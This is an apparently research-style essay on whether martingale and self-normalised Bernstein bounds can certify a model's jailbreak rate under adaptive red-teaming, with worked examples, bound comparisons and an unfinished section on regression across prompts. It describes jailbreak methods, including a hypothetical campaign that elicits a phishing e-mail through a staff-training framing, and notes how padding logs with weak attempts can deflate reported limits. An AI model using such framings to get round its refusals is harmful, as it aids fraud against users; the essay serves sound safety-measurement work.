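# Can self-normalised Bernstein bounds certify a model's jailbreak rate when red-teamers choose prompts adaptively?

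## What a jailbreak rate is, and why adaptive attempts are hard to count

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets a language model to produce something its developer has trained it to refuse. Red-teamers, who may be people or attack programs, look for jailbreaks so that the developer can learn of them before others do. They usually report the share of attacks that worked. A regulator, a customer or the developer's own safety staff will want to treat that share as a property of the model and put a margin of error on it.

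The usual margins of error assume that attacks are independent and have the same chance of success. Red-teamers can break this assumption because they read each reply before choosing the next attack. Some inequalities from the study of sequential experiments, including self-normalised Bernstein bounds, allow for such choices. These bounds limit how far a running sum of errors can drift from zero relative to the variation it has accumulated, and they are tighter when that variation is small. Whether they can certify a jailbreak rate depends first on which rate we mean.

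### A campaign of ten attempts

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model to refuse to write phishing e-mails, which trick people into handing over passwords. A red-teamer gets ten attempts, each a single prompt in a fresh conversation. A judge, either a person or a second program, scores each reply 1 if it contains a usable phishing e-mail and 0 if it does not.

The red-teamer asks for the message outright, then more politely, and the model refuses both times. The third prompt puts the request in a short story. The model refuses again but offers to write the scene without the message. In the fourth prompt, the red-teamer accepts the offer and presses for detail, but doesn't get the message. The fifth presents the request as material for staff training. The reply comes close enough that the red-teamer sends the identical prompt again, and this time the reply contains the message. The red-teamer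 then keeps the staff training framing and varies the details, failing once before succeeding three times in a row.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, $p_t$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score minus $p_t$ | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.50 | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

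The whole run of attempts is called a campaign. The history of an attempt is everything known before the judge scores it, including all earlier prompts, replies and scores; mathematicians call this growing record a filtration. The conditional success probability, $p_t$, is the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds, given the history and the prompt the red-teamer has chosen. It lies strictly between 0 and 1 because the model samples its words at random, which is why the fifth and sixth attempts got different scores from the same prompt. The values of $p_t$ in the table are made up, since in a real campaign we can observe the scores but not $p_t$.

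Attack programs follow the same pattern at greater length. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft Research in which one model writes a test, the target answers and another model judges the answer. Each judgment goes into a memory, which the program uses to select what to probe next. It first covers every category of risk, then devotes more of its budget to areas where it has found failures. On every target with a baseline, it found a higher failure rate than replaying a fixed list of prompts did. Zhang and colleagues warn that these rates don't measure how often the targets fail in deployment, because the program is designed to concentrate on weaknesses.

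### Four rates with one name

The red-teamer's score is four out of ten. At least four quantities are called the "jailbreak rate", and their values differ considerably in this example.

The average rate of the attempts made is the mean of the conditional success probabilities over the attempts the red-teamer actually launched:

$$\bar p_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t .$$

Here the average rate is 0.30. The observed 40% differs from it only because the model's sampling is random. But the average rate depends on the red-teamer's choices. Someone who had asked outright ten times would have had an average rate of about 0.01 against the same model.

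The rate under a stated distribution removes those choices. Write $p(x)$ for the chance that prompt $x$, sent in a fresh conversation, produces a jailbreak, and fix a distribution $D$ over prompts in advance. Then

$$R_D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,].$$

$R_D$ is about 0.01 if $D$ contains only outright requests, and about 0.10 if half of its prompts are the staff-training request from the fifth attempt. The red-teamer drew none of the ten prompts from either distribution, so the score of four out of ten is not, on its own, an estimate of either rate.

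A third quantity is the chance that a fresh campaign succeeds. Let an attacker start over with a budget of $K$ attempts, and let $q_t$ be the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds when all the earlier attempts of that campaign have failed. The campaign produces at least one jailbreak with probability

$$C_K = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{K}(1-q_t).$$

When attempts are independent and share one success probability $p$, this becomes $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts, though no single attempt has become more effective. They add that this formula may not hold for adaptive attacks. After nine failures, $q_{10}$ may be much larger than $q_1$ because the attacker has learned from them, or smaller because the failures indicate a hard goal. For estimating $C_{10}$, the ten attempts in the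 table count as one observation, a success. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, also counts this way, treating an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial with its own budget.

Last comes the worst-case rate, the highest success probability of any prompt in the set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed prompts:

$$p_{\max} = \sup_{x\in\mathcal{X}} p(x).$$

In the example, the worst-case rate is at least 0.70. If every attempt starts a fresh conversation, neither $\bar p_n$ nor $R_D$ can exceed the worst-case rate, though either can be larger than the other. A successful campaign can show that the worst-case rate is high, but an unsuccessful one shows much less, because the red-teamers may not have tried the prompt that would have worked.

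When attackers pursue several goals and give them unequal attention, the jailbreak rate also depends on how it is calculated. *Cortex* distinguishes a pooled rate, which divides all successes by all attempts, from a case-weighted rate, which averages the rates for each case. Suppose a red-teamer makes 90 attempts at one goal, of which 45 succeed, and 10 attempts at each of nine other goals, all of which fail. The pooled rate is 25% and the case-weighted rate is 5%. Adaptive campaigns produce this kind of imbalance because red-teamers go back to what works.

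### The attack success rate as an estimate

Researchers usually report an "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a rate means little unless researchers state which probability it estimates. They define that probability through a threat model with three parts. The success criteria determine which replies count as a jailbreak for a given request. The goal distribution specifies which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. The conditions cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information. The judge in an experiment approximates the success criteria, often poorly, and its errors can distort the measured rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the related point that a harm rate can change while the model stays the same if the testers elicit replies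 differently, score them by another rule, assume a different attacker or sample in another way.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates are comparable when they meet the conditions of conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense for the purpose at hand, and measurement validity means that the reported rates measure those probabilities. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares the two-year survival of one group with the three-year survival of another. A larger sample would shrink the error bars but would not make the comparison meaningful.

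Their leading example, on repeated sampling, is an earlier study by Huang and colleagues that compared two attacks on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request alone and varies the model's sampling settings, scored 89%. But the first attack got one reply per request, while the second got eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and counted as successful if the most promising reply passed the judge. If each reply to a request has at least a 1% chance of success, then 392 independent replies have at least a 98% chance of including a success. So the 31% estimates a rate per reply, averaged over requests, and the 89% is close to a campaign rate for an attacker who makes many attempts but never adapts.

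Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how much the extra replies matter. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another benchmark, sent them unaltered to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature, which makes the output more random. At least one reply was judged a successful jailbreak for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original benchmark had scored 88%. The two experiments used different judges, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the small gap casts doubt on how much the jailbreak methods had added.

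When an attack adapts, cutting the number of searches it can run changes which prompts it reaches, as well as giving it fewer chances to succeed. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, a fixed science-fiction template, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt in response to refusals. When the rewriting attack could run five searches of up to five rounds each and the template got one reply, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the template on 32%. When the rewriting attack had one search of up to five rounds and the template got five replies, the rates were 16% and 66%. The comparison covered only 50 requests and nobody repeated the runs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the reversal still illustrates how much the budget can matter.

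### What a certificate must contain

A certificate, in the sense that matters here, has four components: a named quantity, an upper limit on it, a confidence level, and the assumptions under which the limit holds. The simplest case is a single fixed prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, consider the probability that a model answers one given prompt harmfully, and they apply the Clopper–Pearson interval, a classical method for coin-like trials. If $n$ replies contain no harmful one, the upper end of the interval at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

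$$1-\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

With 300 harmless replies and $\alpha = 0.05$, this comes to about 1.2%. We can then certify with 95% confidence that the chance of this prompt producing a harmful reply is at most 1.2%, provided that the replies are independent draws from the same model under the same settings and that the classifier labels them correctly. The 95% means that, over many uses, the method yields an interval that misses the true value at most one time in twenty.

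*BEAVER* (2025) extends the idea from one prompt to a distribution. BEAVER is a program that computes firm limits on the probability that a model's reply breaks a rule. In one test, the distribution $D$ consisted of requests for private e-mail addresses, each paired at random with an adversarial system prompt. The researchers drew 300 prompts from $D$ before examining any of them, then counted those for which the model would leak an address with probability above 10%. For each of five open models, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in $D$ were of this kind. The result holds for the exact weights tested, one sampling temperature, a cap on reply length and a fixed rule for what counts as a leak. Because it is a lower limit, it can certify only that a model is risky. An upper limit would require counting every prompt that the program left undecided as a bad one.

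Both results assume that trials are independent and identically distributed. For the ten attempts above, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an interval from about 12% to 74%. That interval is for a single success probability shared by all ten attempts, and the campaign has no such probability. The assumption can fail even without an adaptive attacker. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, reports attack success rates with Wilson intervals, which also assume independent trials with the same success probability. It runs 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and computes the intervals as if these were 5,000 separate trials. Runs of the same prompt tend to have more similar results than runs of different prompts, and to the extent that they do, the intervals are too narrow for conclusions about prompts in general.

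A red-teamer's choice of when to stop can also invalidate an ordinary confidence interval, which assumes a sample size that does not depend on the results. The red-teamer may quit at the first success or continue until the numbers look reassuring. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, simulated 10,000 long runs of fair coin tosses and recomputed a standard 95% interval as the tosses came in. The share of runs in which the interval had missed the true probability of heads at least once rose well above 5%.

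### Fair bets and intervals that allow stopping

Even when someone chooses the coins, each toss still matches its coin's bias on average. Suppose a player has a drawer of coins, each with a known probability of heads, which is its bias. He tosses one, looks at the result and then picks the next. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0, and subtract the coin's bias from the score. For a coin with bias 0.2, the difference is +0.8 with probability 0.2 and −0.2 with probability 0.8, so its expected value is $0.2\times 0.8 - 0.8\times 0.2 = 0$. The same holds for every other coin in the drawer. The expected difference given the history is therefore zero however the player chooses, as long as he chooses before the toss. Such a difference is called a martingale difference, and the running sum of these differences is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present one.

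An attempt's score minus $p_t$ is a martingale difference for the same reason. In the table, the ten differences add up to +1.0, so their average is 0.10, the gap between the observed 40% and the average rate of 30%.

To limit such gaps at all times at once, statisticians turn to gambling. Suppose a gambler doubts that a certain coin is fair. She starts with 1 unit of money and before every toss stakes half of what she has on heads, at even odds. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the two factors average to 1 and her wealth is a martingale; since she never stakes more than she owns, it never falls below zero. Eight heads in a row would take her to 25.6. She could also reach 20 later and by many other routes. Ville's inequality puts a ceiling on all the routes together: a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 ever reaches 20 with probability at most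 1/20, or 5%. In general, for a wealth process $M_t$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\left(\exists\, t\ge 1:\ M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)\le \alpha .$$

Suppose the gambler stops as soon as she holds 20 or more, or at some deadline if that never happens. Because the bets are fair, her expected wealth when she stops is 1. If she reaches 20 with probability $q$, her expected wealth is at least $20q$, since her wealth is never negative. So $q$ is at most 1/20, and because the deadline can be arbitrarily late, the same limit holds for unlimited play. Markov's inequality gives this limit for a single moment fixed in advance, and *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) presents Ville's inequality as its extension to an infinite horizon. The limit still holds if the gambler varies her stakes from toss to toss based on earlier results, provided each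 bet is fair when she places it.

From the betting game one can build an interval. Take a coin of unknown bias and let one gambler bet against each possible value of the bias, at odds that would be fair if that value were the true one. At any moment, keep the values whose gamblers hold less than 20 and discard the rest. After the eight heads in a row, the value 0.5 goes. The gambler who bets against the true value reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, so with probability at least 95% the true value never drops out. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe this construction in general form. Its product is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all cover their targets at once with the stated probability:

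$$P(\theta_t \in \mathrm{CI}_t \ \text{for all } t\ge 1)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Whoever collects the data may check the results after every toss and stop for any reason, including one found in the data. This freedom requires a wider interval than the ordinary fixed-sample one. Howard and colleagues give a version that is at most twice as wide across five orders of magnitude in sample size.

The target $\theta_t$ in the formula has a subscript because it may change as the data come in. Howard and colleagues construct their intervals for the average conditional expectation of the observations so far, and the observations need not be independent or have the same mean. For a campaign's scores, this target is the mean of $p_1$ to $p_t$, which is the average rate of the attempts made.

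## The view that martingale bounds hold however the attacks are chosen

Most researchers who put a margin of error on a jailbreak rate assume that attempts are independent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the prompt, is typical. It reports the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak, with Wilson intervals, and uses tests that treat prompts as independent to compare defences.

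The case for martingale bounds is that they require neither independence nor the same success probability for every attack. The score minus $p_t$ is a martingale difference by construction, like a coin toss minus the coin's bias, so no data could disprove it.

What the red-teamer does between attempts affects only the next $p_t$. She may change the subject, borrow a colleague's prompt, switch to an attack program or stop for a week. The expected difference stays at zero as long as she chooses the prompt before the model samples its reply and the log keeps every attempt. Those conditions can fail in practice, but they are much weaker than independence. However, the bound applies only to the average rate over the attempts made.

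### From Freedman's inequality to self-normalised bounds

In *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, Freedman (1973) proved that the sum of a sequence of dependent variables, each between 0 and 1, is very unlikely to end up far from the sum of their conditional expectations. The number of jailbreaks in a campaign is therefore very likely to stay close to $p_1+\dots+p_n$. He also showed that if every conditional probability is small and their sum is nearly constant at $a$, the number of events is approximately Poisson with parameter $a$. The probability of a Poisson variable being zero is $e^{-a}$, or about 5% for $a=3$.

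Two years later, Freedman (1975), in *On Tail Probabilities for Martingales*, replaced the number of observations with the sum of the conditional variances of each step. This sum is the predictable variance, written $\langle M\rangle_n$ for a martingale $M_n$. For a score of 0 or 1, the conditional variance is $p_t(1-p_t)$, so an attempt with a 1% chance of success adds 0.0099 and an attempt with a 50% chance adds 0.25. In the ten-attempt campaign described earlier, the predictable variance reaches 1.33, of which the first four attempts contribute 0.10 and the last four 0.91.

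Fan and Wang (2018), in *Bernstein type inequalities for self-normalized martingales with applications*, restate Freedman's inequality for a martingale whose differences are at most 1:

$$P\left(M_n\ge x \ \text{and}\ \langle M\rangle_n\le v\right)\le \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2(v+x/3)}\right).$$

Freedman's inequality is the martingale counterpart of Bernstein's inequality for independent variables (Tropp, 2011, *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*). It is a Bernstein-type bound because it has the variance $v$ in the denominator. A Hoeffding-type bound uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 attempts at 95% confidence, it allows the average rate to exceed the observed share by 3.9 percentage points, however rare jailbreaks are. If every $p_t$ is about 0.01, the predictable variance is 9.9 and Freedman's inequality allows only 0.88 points.

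But $v$ is a number that we must name in advance, and the variance of an adaptive campaign depends on what the red-teamer tries. A self-normalised bound avoids this by dividing the martingale by its own accumulated variation. de la Peña (1999), in *A General Class of Exponential Inequalities for Martingales and Ratios*, proved several bounds of this kind. For differences between −1 and 1, one of them reads

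$$P\left(\frac{M_n}{\langle M\rangle_n}\ge x \ \text{and}\ \langle M\rangle_n\ge y \ \text{for some } n\right)\le \exp\left(-\frac{x^2y}{2(1+x)}\right).$$

The words "for some $n$" cover the whole run, so the red-teamer can stop when she likes.

Bercu and Touati (2018), in *New insights on concentration inequalities for self-normalized martingales*, contrast two measures of accumulated variation, the predictable variance and the total quadratic variation, which is the sum of the squared differences that actually occurred. For the ten attempts, the total quadratic variation is 1.27, close to the predictable variance of 1.33, but Bercu and Touati warn that the two can behave very differently when $n$ is small. Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025), in *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, divide by the predictable variance and call their result Bernstein-type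 for that reason. Their result applies to vectors, which regression across prompts requires.

We cannot observe either measure in a red-teaming campaign because both depend on the unknown $p_t$. Howard and colleagues therefore replace $p_t$ with a prediction. Their interval is valid for any prediction based on the earlier scores, and a better prediction makes it narrower. For jailbreaks scored 0 or 1, though, a more direct argument gives tighter limits.

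### A thousand attempts without a success

Suppose that every attempt so far has failed. Imagine a gambler who knows each $p_t$, starts with 1 unit, and before every attempt stakes all her money on failure at fair odds. A failure multiplies her wealth by $1/(1-p_t)$ and a success ruins her. If $p_t=0.2$, for example, a failure multiplies her wealth by 1.25, and the expected multiplier is $0.8\times1.25+0.2\times0=1$. Her wealth is therefore a nonnegative martingale, and after $n$ failures it equals

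$$M_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1-p_t}.$$

Nobody could really play this game, because nobody knows $p_t$. But Ville's inequality still applies, so her wealth ever reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. Taking logarithms, we can say with 95% confidence that, for as long as the record stays clean,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\ln(1-p_t)<\ln 20\approx 3.0 .$$

Since $-\ln(1-p)$ is never less than $p$, the $p_t$ themselves add up to less than $\ln 20$. After 1,000 failed attempts, their average is below 0.30%. The curve $-\ln(1-p)$ also bends upwards, which gives the slightly sharper form

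$$\bar p_n<1-20^{-1/n},$$

or 0.299% for $n=1{,}000$.

This is exactly the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for 1,000 independent trials with a common success probability. (Nazeri and colleagues' formula has $\alpha/2$ in place of $\alpha$ because their interval is two-sided.) So dropping the assumptions of independence, a common rate and a fixed sample size doesn't widen the limit when the record is clean.

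To defeat the bound, a red-teamer would need a clean record together with a high average success rate. She could make a single attempt with a 95% chance of success, which fails 5% of the time. She could make 1,000 attempts with a 0.299% chance each, which all fail with probability 5%. Or she could start with hopeless prompts and move to stronger ones as the clean record grows. Under each plan, the sum of the $-\ln(1-p_t)$ has to reach $\ln 20$ before the first success, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

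The bound also holds if the red-teamer chooses the reporting date after seeing the results. Howard and colleagues prove that an interval that covers its target at all times at once also covers it at any random time, even one chosen after the data are in. Suppose the first jailbreak comes on attempt 413 and the red-teamer reports only the 412 failures before it. Her limit of 0.72% is still valid, but only for the average rate of those 412 attempts.

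### Allowing for successes

The gambler who stakes everything is ruined at the first jailbreak, and her wealth gives no further information. She should keep some money back. Let $Y_t$ be the score of attempt $t$, and let each attempt multiply her wealth by

$$\frac{1-Y_t/2}{1-p_t/2}.$$

The expected value of the numerator is $1-p_t/2$, so the bet is fair. With $p_t=0.2$, a failure multiplies her wealth by 1.11 and a success by 0.56. If the campaign has produced $S$ successes, her wealth is

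$$M_n=2^{-S}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1-p_t/2}.$$

This too stays below 20 with probability at least 95%. Taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\ln\left(1-\frac{p_t}{2}\right)<\ln 20+S\ln 2 ,$$

and the same argument about the shape of the curve turns this into a limit on the average rate:

$$\bar p_n<2\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{\ln 20+S\ln 2}{n}\right)\right).$$

For 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, the numerator is $2.996+6.931=9.927$ and the limit is 1.98%. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which requires independent trials with a common rate, is about 1.7%. Allowing red-teamers to adapt and stop at will raises the limit by about 0.3 percentage points in this example. The ten-attempt campaign, with four successes, gives a limit of 88%. This is correct, since the true average rate was 30%, but ten attempts are too few to give a useful limit.

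The size of the stake is a choice, and the analyst has to make it before the campaign. If a success multiplies the numerator by $1-\lambda$ instead of one half, the limit becomes

$$\bar p_n<\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{\ln 20-S\ln(1-\lambda)}{n}\right)\right).$$

Setting $\lambda=0.5$ is close to the best choice for 10 successes in 1,000. With 100 successes, it gives a limit of 14.0%, while a more cautious $\lambda=0.2$ gives 12.5%. With no successes, $\lambda=0.5$ gives 0.60%, twice the limit from staking everything.

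An analyst may want to use the all-or-nothing limit if the record is clean and the half-stake limit if it isn't. If each limit has a 5% chance of error, choosing between them this way could raise the total chance of error to 10%. She can keep the total within 5% by allowing each limit a 2.5% chance, which replaces $\ln 20$ with $\ln 40$. The limits then rise to 0.37% for a clean record and 2.11% for 10 successes in 1,000.

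*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, uses a version of this result, a lemma from Dann and colleagues for 0-or-1 variables whose probabilities depend on the past. With probability at least 95%, the sum of the $p_t$ is at most $2(S+\ln 20)$ at every $n$. For 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, this limits the average $p_t$ to 2.6%. The bound is looser than the one from the half-stake argument because each success adds 2 to the limit on the sum, rather than at most $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39.

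### Why binary scores need no variance estimate

Although a Bernstein-type bound depends on the variance, neither of these limits contains an estimate of it. For a score of 0 or 1, $p_t$ determines the conditional variance, which is $p_t(1-p_t)$ and so at most $p_t$. The predictable variance therefore cannot exceed the sum of the $p_t$, which is the quantity we are trying to limit.

We can put this straight into Freedman's argument. Write $T$ for the sum of the $p_t$ and $V$ for the predictable variance. Fan and Wang quote a lemma of Freedman's from which it follows that, for any $\lambda>0$ chosen in advance, the process

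$$\exp\left(\lambda(T-S)-(e^{\lambda}-1-\lambda)V\right)$$

is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is at most its present one. It starts at 1, and Ville's inequality applies to it as well. So with 95% confidence the exponent stays below $\ln20$. Replacing $V$ with the larger $T$ and solving for $T$, we get

$$T<\frac{\lambda S+\ln 20}{1+2\lambda-e^{\lambda}},$$

provided the denominator is positive. With $\lambda=0.45$ and 10 successes, $T$ is below 22.6, so the average rate over 1,000 attempts is below 2.26%. The half-stake limit of 1.98% is tighter because it uses the exact odds of a two-valued score, while Freedman's lemma has to hold for any difference with the same variance and bound.

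Howard and colleagues compared four kinds of interval in 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 independent observations each. When each observation was 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, a Hoeffding-type interval was far too wide. Calculating the variance from the mean gave an interval of the right scale. Estimating the variance separately, and properly allowing for error in the estimate, gave one nearly as narrow. Treating the estimated variance as exact produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true mean too often.

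They also tried a variable with three possible values, one of them rare and very large. The mean of such a variable no longer determines its variance, and the interval that relied on the mean was too wide. Only the interval with a properly estimated variance was both tight and reliable. Red-teamers face a similar problem when a judge grades replies on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of ruling yes or no, because the mean grade doesn't determine the variance.

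### An interval that estimates the variance

Empirical Bernstein bounds estimate the variance from the data. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give a recent one for any observations between 0 and 1. Like Howard and colleagues, they target the average conditional mean, which here is the average rate of the attempts made. They define the history as the earlier observations alone, but their proof works the same way when the history also includes the prompts.

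The method begins with a prediction of each score from the earlier ones. Chugg and Ramdas recommend

$$\hat Y_t=\frac{1}{t}\left(\frac12+\sum_{i<t}Y_i\right),$$

which starts at one half and soon settles near the observed success rate. The size of each prediction error then goes through the function $\psi(x)=-\ln(1-x)-x$. For small errors this is about $x^2/2$, but it grows without limit as the error approaches 1. The accumulated variation is

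$$U_n=\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\psi\left(|Y_t-\hat Y_t|\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is a tuning constant, fixed in advance, for which Chugg and Ramdas suggest 0.25. Their Theorem 3.3 states that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the average rate lies within $W_n$ of the observed share at every $n$ from a certain starting point on, where

$$W_n=\frac{2}{n}\sqrt{U_n\left(\ln\frac{\kappa Z/\alpha}{1-e^{-U_n/4}}+\frac12\ln(2U_n)\right)}$$

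and $Z$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between $-1/\kappa$ and $1/\kappa$. The starting point is the first $n$ at which

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{U_n}}\left(e^{U_n/4}-\frac12\right)\ge\frac{\kappa Z\sqrt{2\pi}}{\alpha}.$$

If the 10 successes in 1,000 attempts fall on every hundredth attempt, then with $\kappa=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.05$, $Z$ is 0.9999, $U_n$ is 46.2 and $W_n$ is 2.7 percentage points. The upper end of the interval is about 3.7%, nearly twice the half-stake limit of 1.98%. The interval's being two-sided explains only a little of this gap, since the half-stake limit at 2.5% error is 2.11%.

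Most of the extra width comes from how the method treats rare events. When the prediction is about 0.01 and a jailbreak occurs, the error is about 0.99. Half the square of that error is 0.49, but $\psi(0.99)$ is about 3.6. The ten successes therefore add 37.9 to $U_n$, while the 990 failures add only 0.3. More data does not remove the extra width. Chugg and Ramdas show that, for independent draws from one distribution, the width eventually depends on the average of $\psi(|Y-\mu|)$, where $\mu$ is the mean. The width of a bound that uses the true variance would depend on half the variance instead. For a variable that is 1 with probability 0.1, they calculate that the average of $\psi(|Y-\mu|)$ is 0.144 and half the variance is 0.045. With probability 0.01, the figures are 0.036 and 0.005, which makes the interval about 2.7 times as wide as the ideal one in the long run.

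The upper end also depends on when the successes occur. It is 2.6% if the ten successes are the first ten attempts and 3.9% if they are the last ten. The half-stake limit depends only on the number of successes.

If no attempt ever succeeds, the formula never becomes valid at $\kappa=0.25$. The condition for the starting point requires $U_n$ to reach about 13.0, and $U_n$ starts at 8. The prediction errors are $1/2, 1/4, 1/6$ and so on, and the sum of $\psi$ over all of them is only 0.284, so $U_n$ never exceeds 8.3. Chugg and Ramdas also give a version that is valid from the first attempt but needs a numerical search instead of a formula. After 1,000 failed attempts, its upper limit is about 1.0%. Choosing $\kappa=0.15$ before starting would make the formula valid immediately, but the limit would then be 1.6%.

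Howard and colleagues give an explicit 95% formula of their own, which also estimates the variance. The table sets its results beside the others.

| Method | Upper limit, 0 of 1,000 | Upper limit, 10 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one-sided (independent attempts, common rate) | 0.30% | 1.7% |
| Gambler stakes everything | 0.30% | none |
| Gambler stakes about half | 0.60% | 1.98% |
| Freedman's lemma, $\lambda=0.45$ | 0.90% | 2.26% |
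| Lemma of Dann and colleagues | 0.60% | 2.6% |
| Chugg and Ramdas, closed form, $\kappa=0.25$ | never valid | 3.7% |
| Chugg and Ramdas, numerical version, $\kappa=0.25$ | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Howard and colleagues, explicit formula | 1.5% | 3.9% |

The last three rows come from two-sided intervals, and the 10 successes are evenly spaced wherever their order matters. Empirical Bernstein bounds are the wrong choice for a yes-or-no judge and a low jailbreak rate. These results don't count against them in general, because they are designed for any scores between 0 and 1.

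Like the gambling limits, they track an average that changes over time. Chugg and Ramdas simulated 0-or-1 observations whose success probability fell from 0.8 to 0.2 after a tenth of the run. Their interval and that of Howard and colleagues both tracked the average conditional mean. A well-known interval by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas did not, because it assumes that the conditional mean never changes. That interval also permits stopping at any time, so an "anytime-valid" method is not automatically safe to use when a red-teamer adapts.

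For the same reason, an analyst can't keep the tightest limit found so far. She may intersect all the earlier intervals when the target is a single fixed number, since each interval covers it. If the target moves, the intersection may even become empty, as Howard and colleagues point out. A limit of 0.30% after 1,000 failed attempts still holds for those attempts, but it may not hold for the average after 2,000 if the red-teamer has since found an attack that works.

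### Two red-teamers and one model

The main objection is that the number may not be useful, even though all of this mathematics is correct. Suppose that Ruth and Tom test the same model, with the same settings and the same judge, and each makes 1,000 attempts in fresh conversations. Ruth repeatedly sends a handful of prompts that the model almost always refuses. Each attempt has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and none succeeds. Tom soon finds a prompt that works about four times in five and keeps sending it, and 800 of his 1,000 attempts succeed.

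Ruth's clean record gives an average rate below 0.30%. The half-stake formula gives an upper limit of 85.5% on Tom's average success rate. Applied to his 200 failures instead of his successes, the same formula limits his average failure rate to 26.4%, so his average success rate is at least 73.6%. Each of these limits holds with 95% confidence, and in this example each is true. Yet the same model has received certificates of "below 0.30%" and "above 73.6%". Each figure describes only the prompts that one person chose to send, so neither is the model's jailbreak rate.

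Pooling Ruth's and Tom's records doesn't help. They have 800 successes in 2,000 attempts, but that 40% rate depends on how long each of them worked. Adding weak attempts lowers it. If Tom follows his 1,000 attempts with 9,000 like Ruth's, and all 9,000 fail, the half-stake limit falls from 85.5% to 10.8%. The model is no safer, and Tom's prompt still works four times in five. A developer who pays for red-teaming and publishes the limit therefore has an incentive to add weak attempts.

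The judge can change the figure just as much. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly sent unchanged requests to a model and found an apparent success rate of 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when the language model Qwen3 evaluated the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. A martingale bound applied to one judge's scores limits the average chance that the same judge awards a 1.

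Defenders of the martingale approach can reply that sometimes we want to know only about the attempts that were made. A company that logs and scores every attack on its live service in March may want to know how exposed the model was to those attacks. The average jailbreak rate over the log measures that, even though the attackers learned from one another and nobody knows how they chose their prompts. The rate describes only the March attacks and may not apply to other attackers.

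Whatever Tom's habits, his record also supports the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the worst-case rate is at least 73.6%, because the worst-case rate is never below the average rate in fresh conversations. Padding the log can lower this bound but not invalidate it. Ruth's 1,000 failures are compatible with a worst-case rate of 80%, since she never tried Tom's prompt.

To turn either record into a rate under a stated distribution $D$, we would need to know how the prompts that Ruth and Tom tried relate to the prompts in $D$, and we can't learn that from the scores alone. But if similar prompts have similar chances of success, we may learn about many untried prompts from a few attempts.

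## The view that a regression across prompts can turn attempts into a rate for the model

Regression is the usual way to apply what we learn from some cases to others that we haven't seen. To use it here, we describe each prompt by a vector $x$, a list of numbers scaled so that its length is at most 1. An embedding would do, which is a vector that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Then we assume that a single unknown vector $f^*$ determines every prompt's chance of success:

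$$p(x)=\mu(\langle f^*,x\rangle),\qquad \mu(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The inner product $\langle f^*,x\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. It is the log-odds of a jailbreak, and the logistic function $\mu$ turns it into a probability. Log-odds of −9.2 correspond to a probability of 0.01%, −4.6 to 1%, 0 to 50% and 1.4 to 80%.

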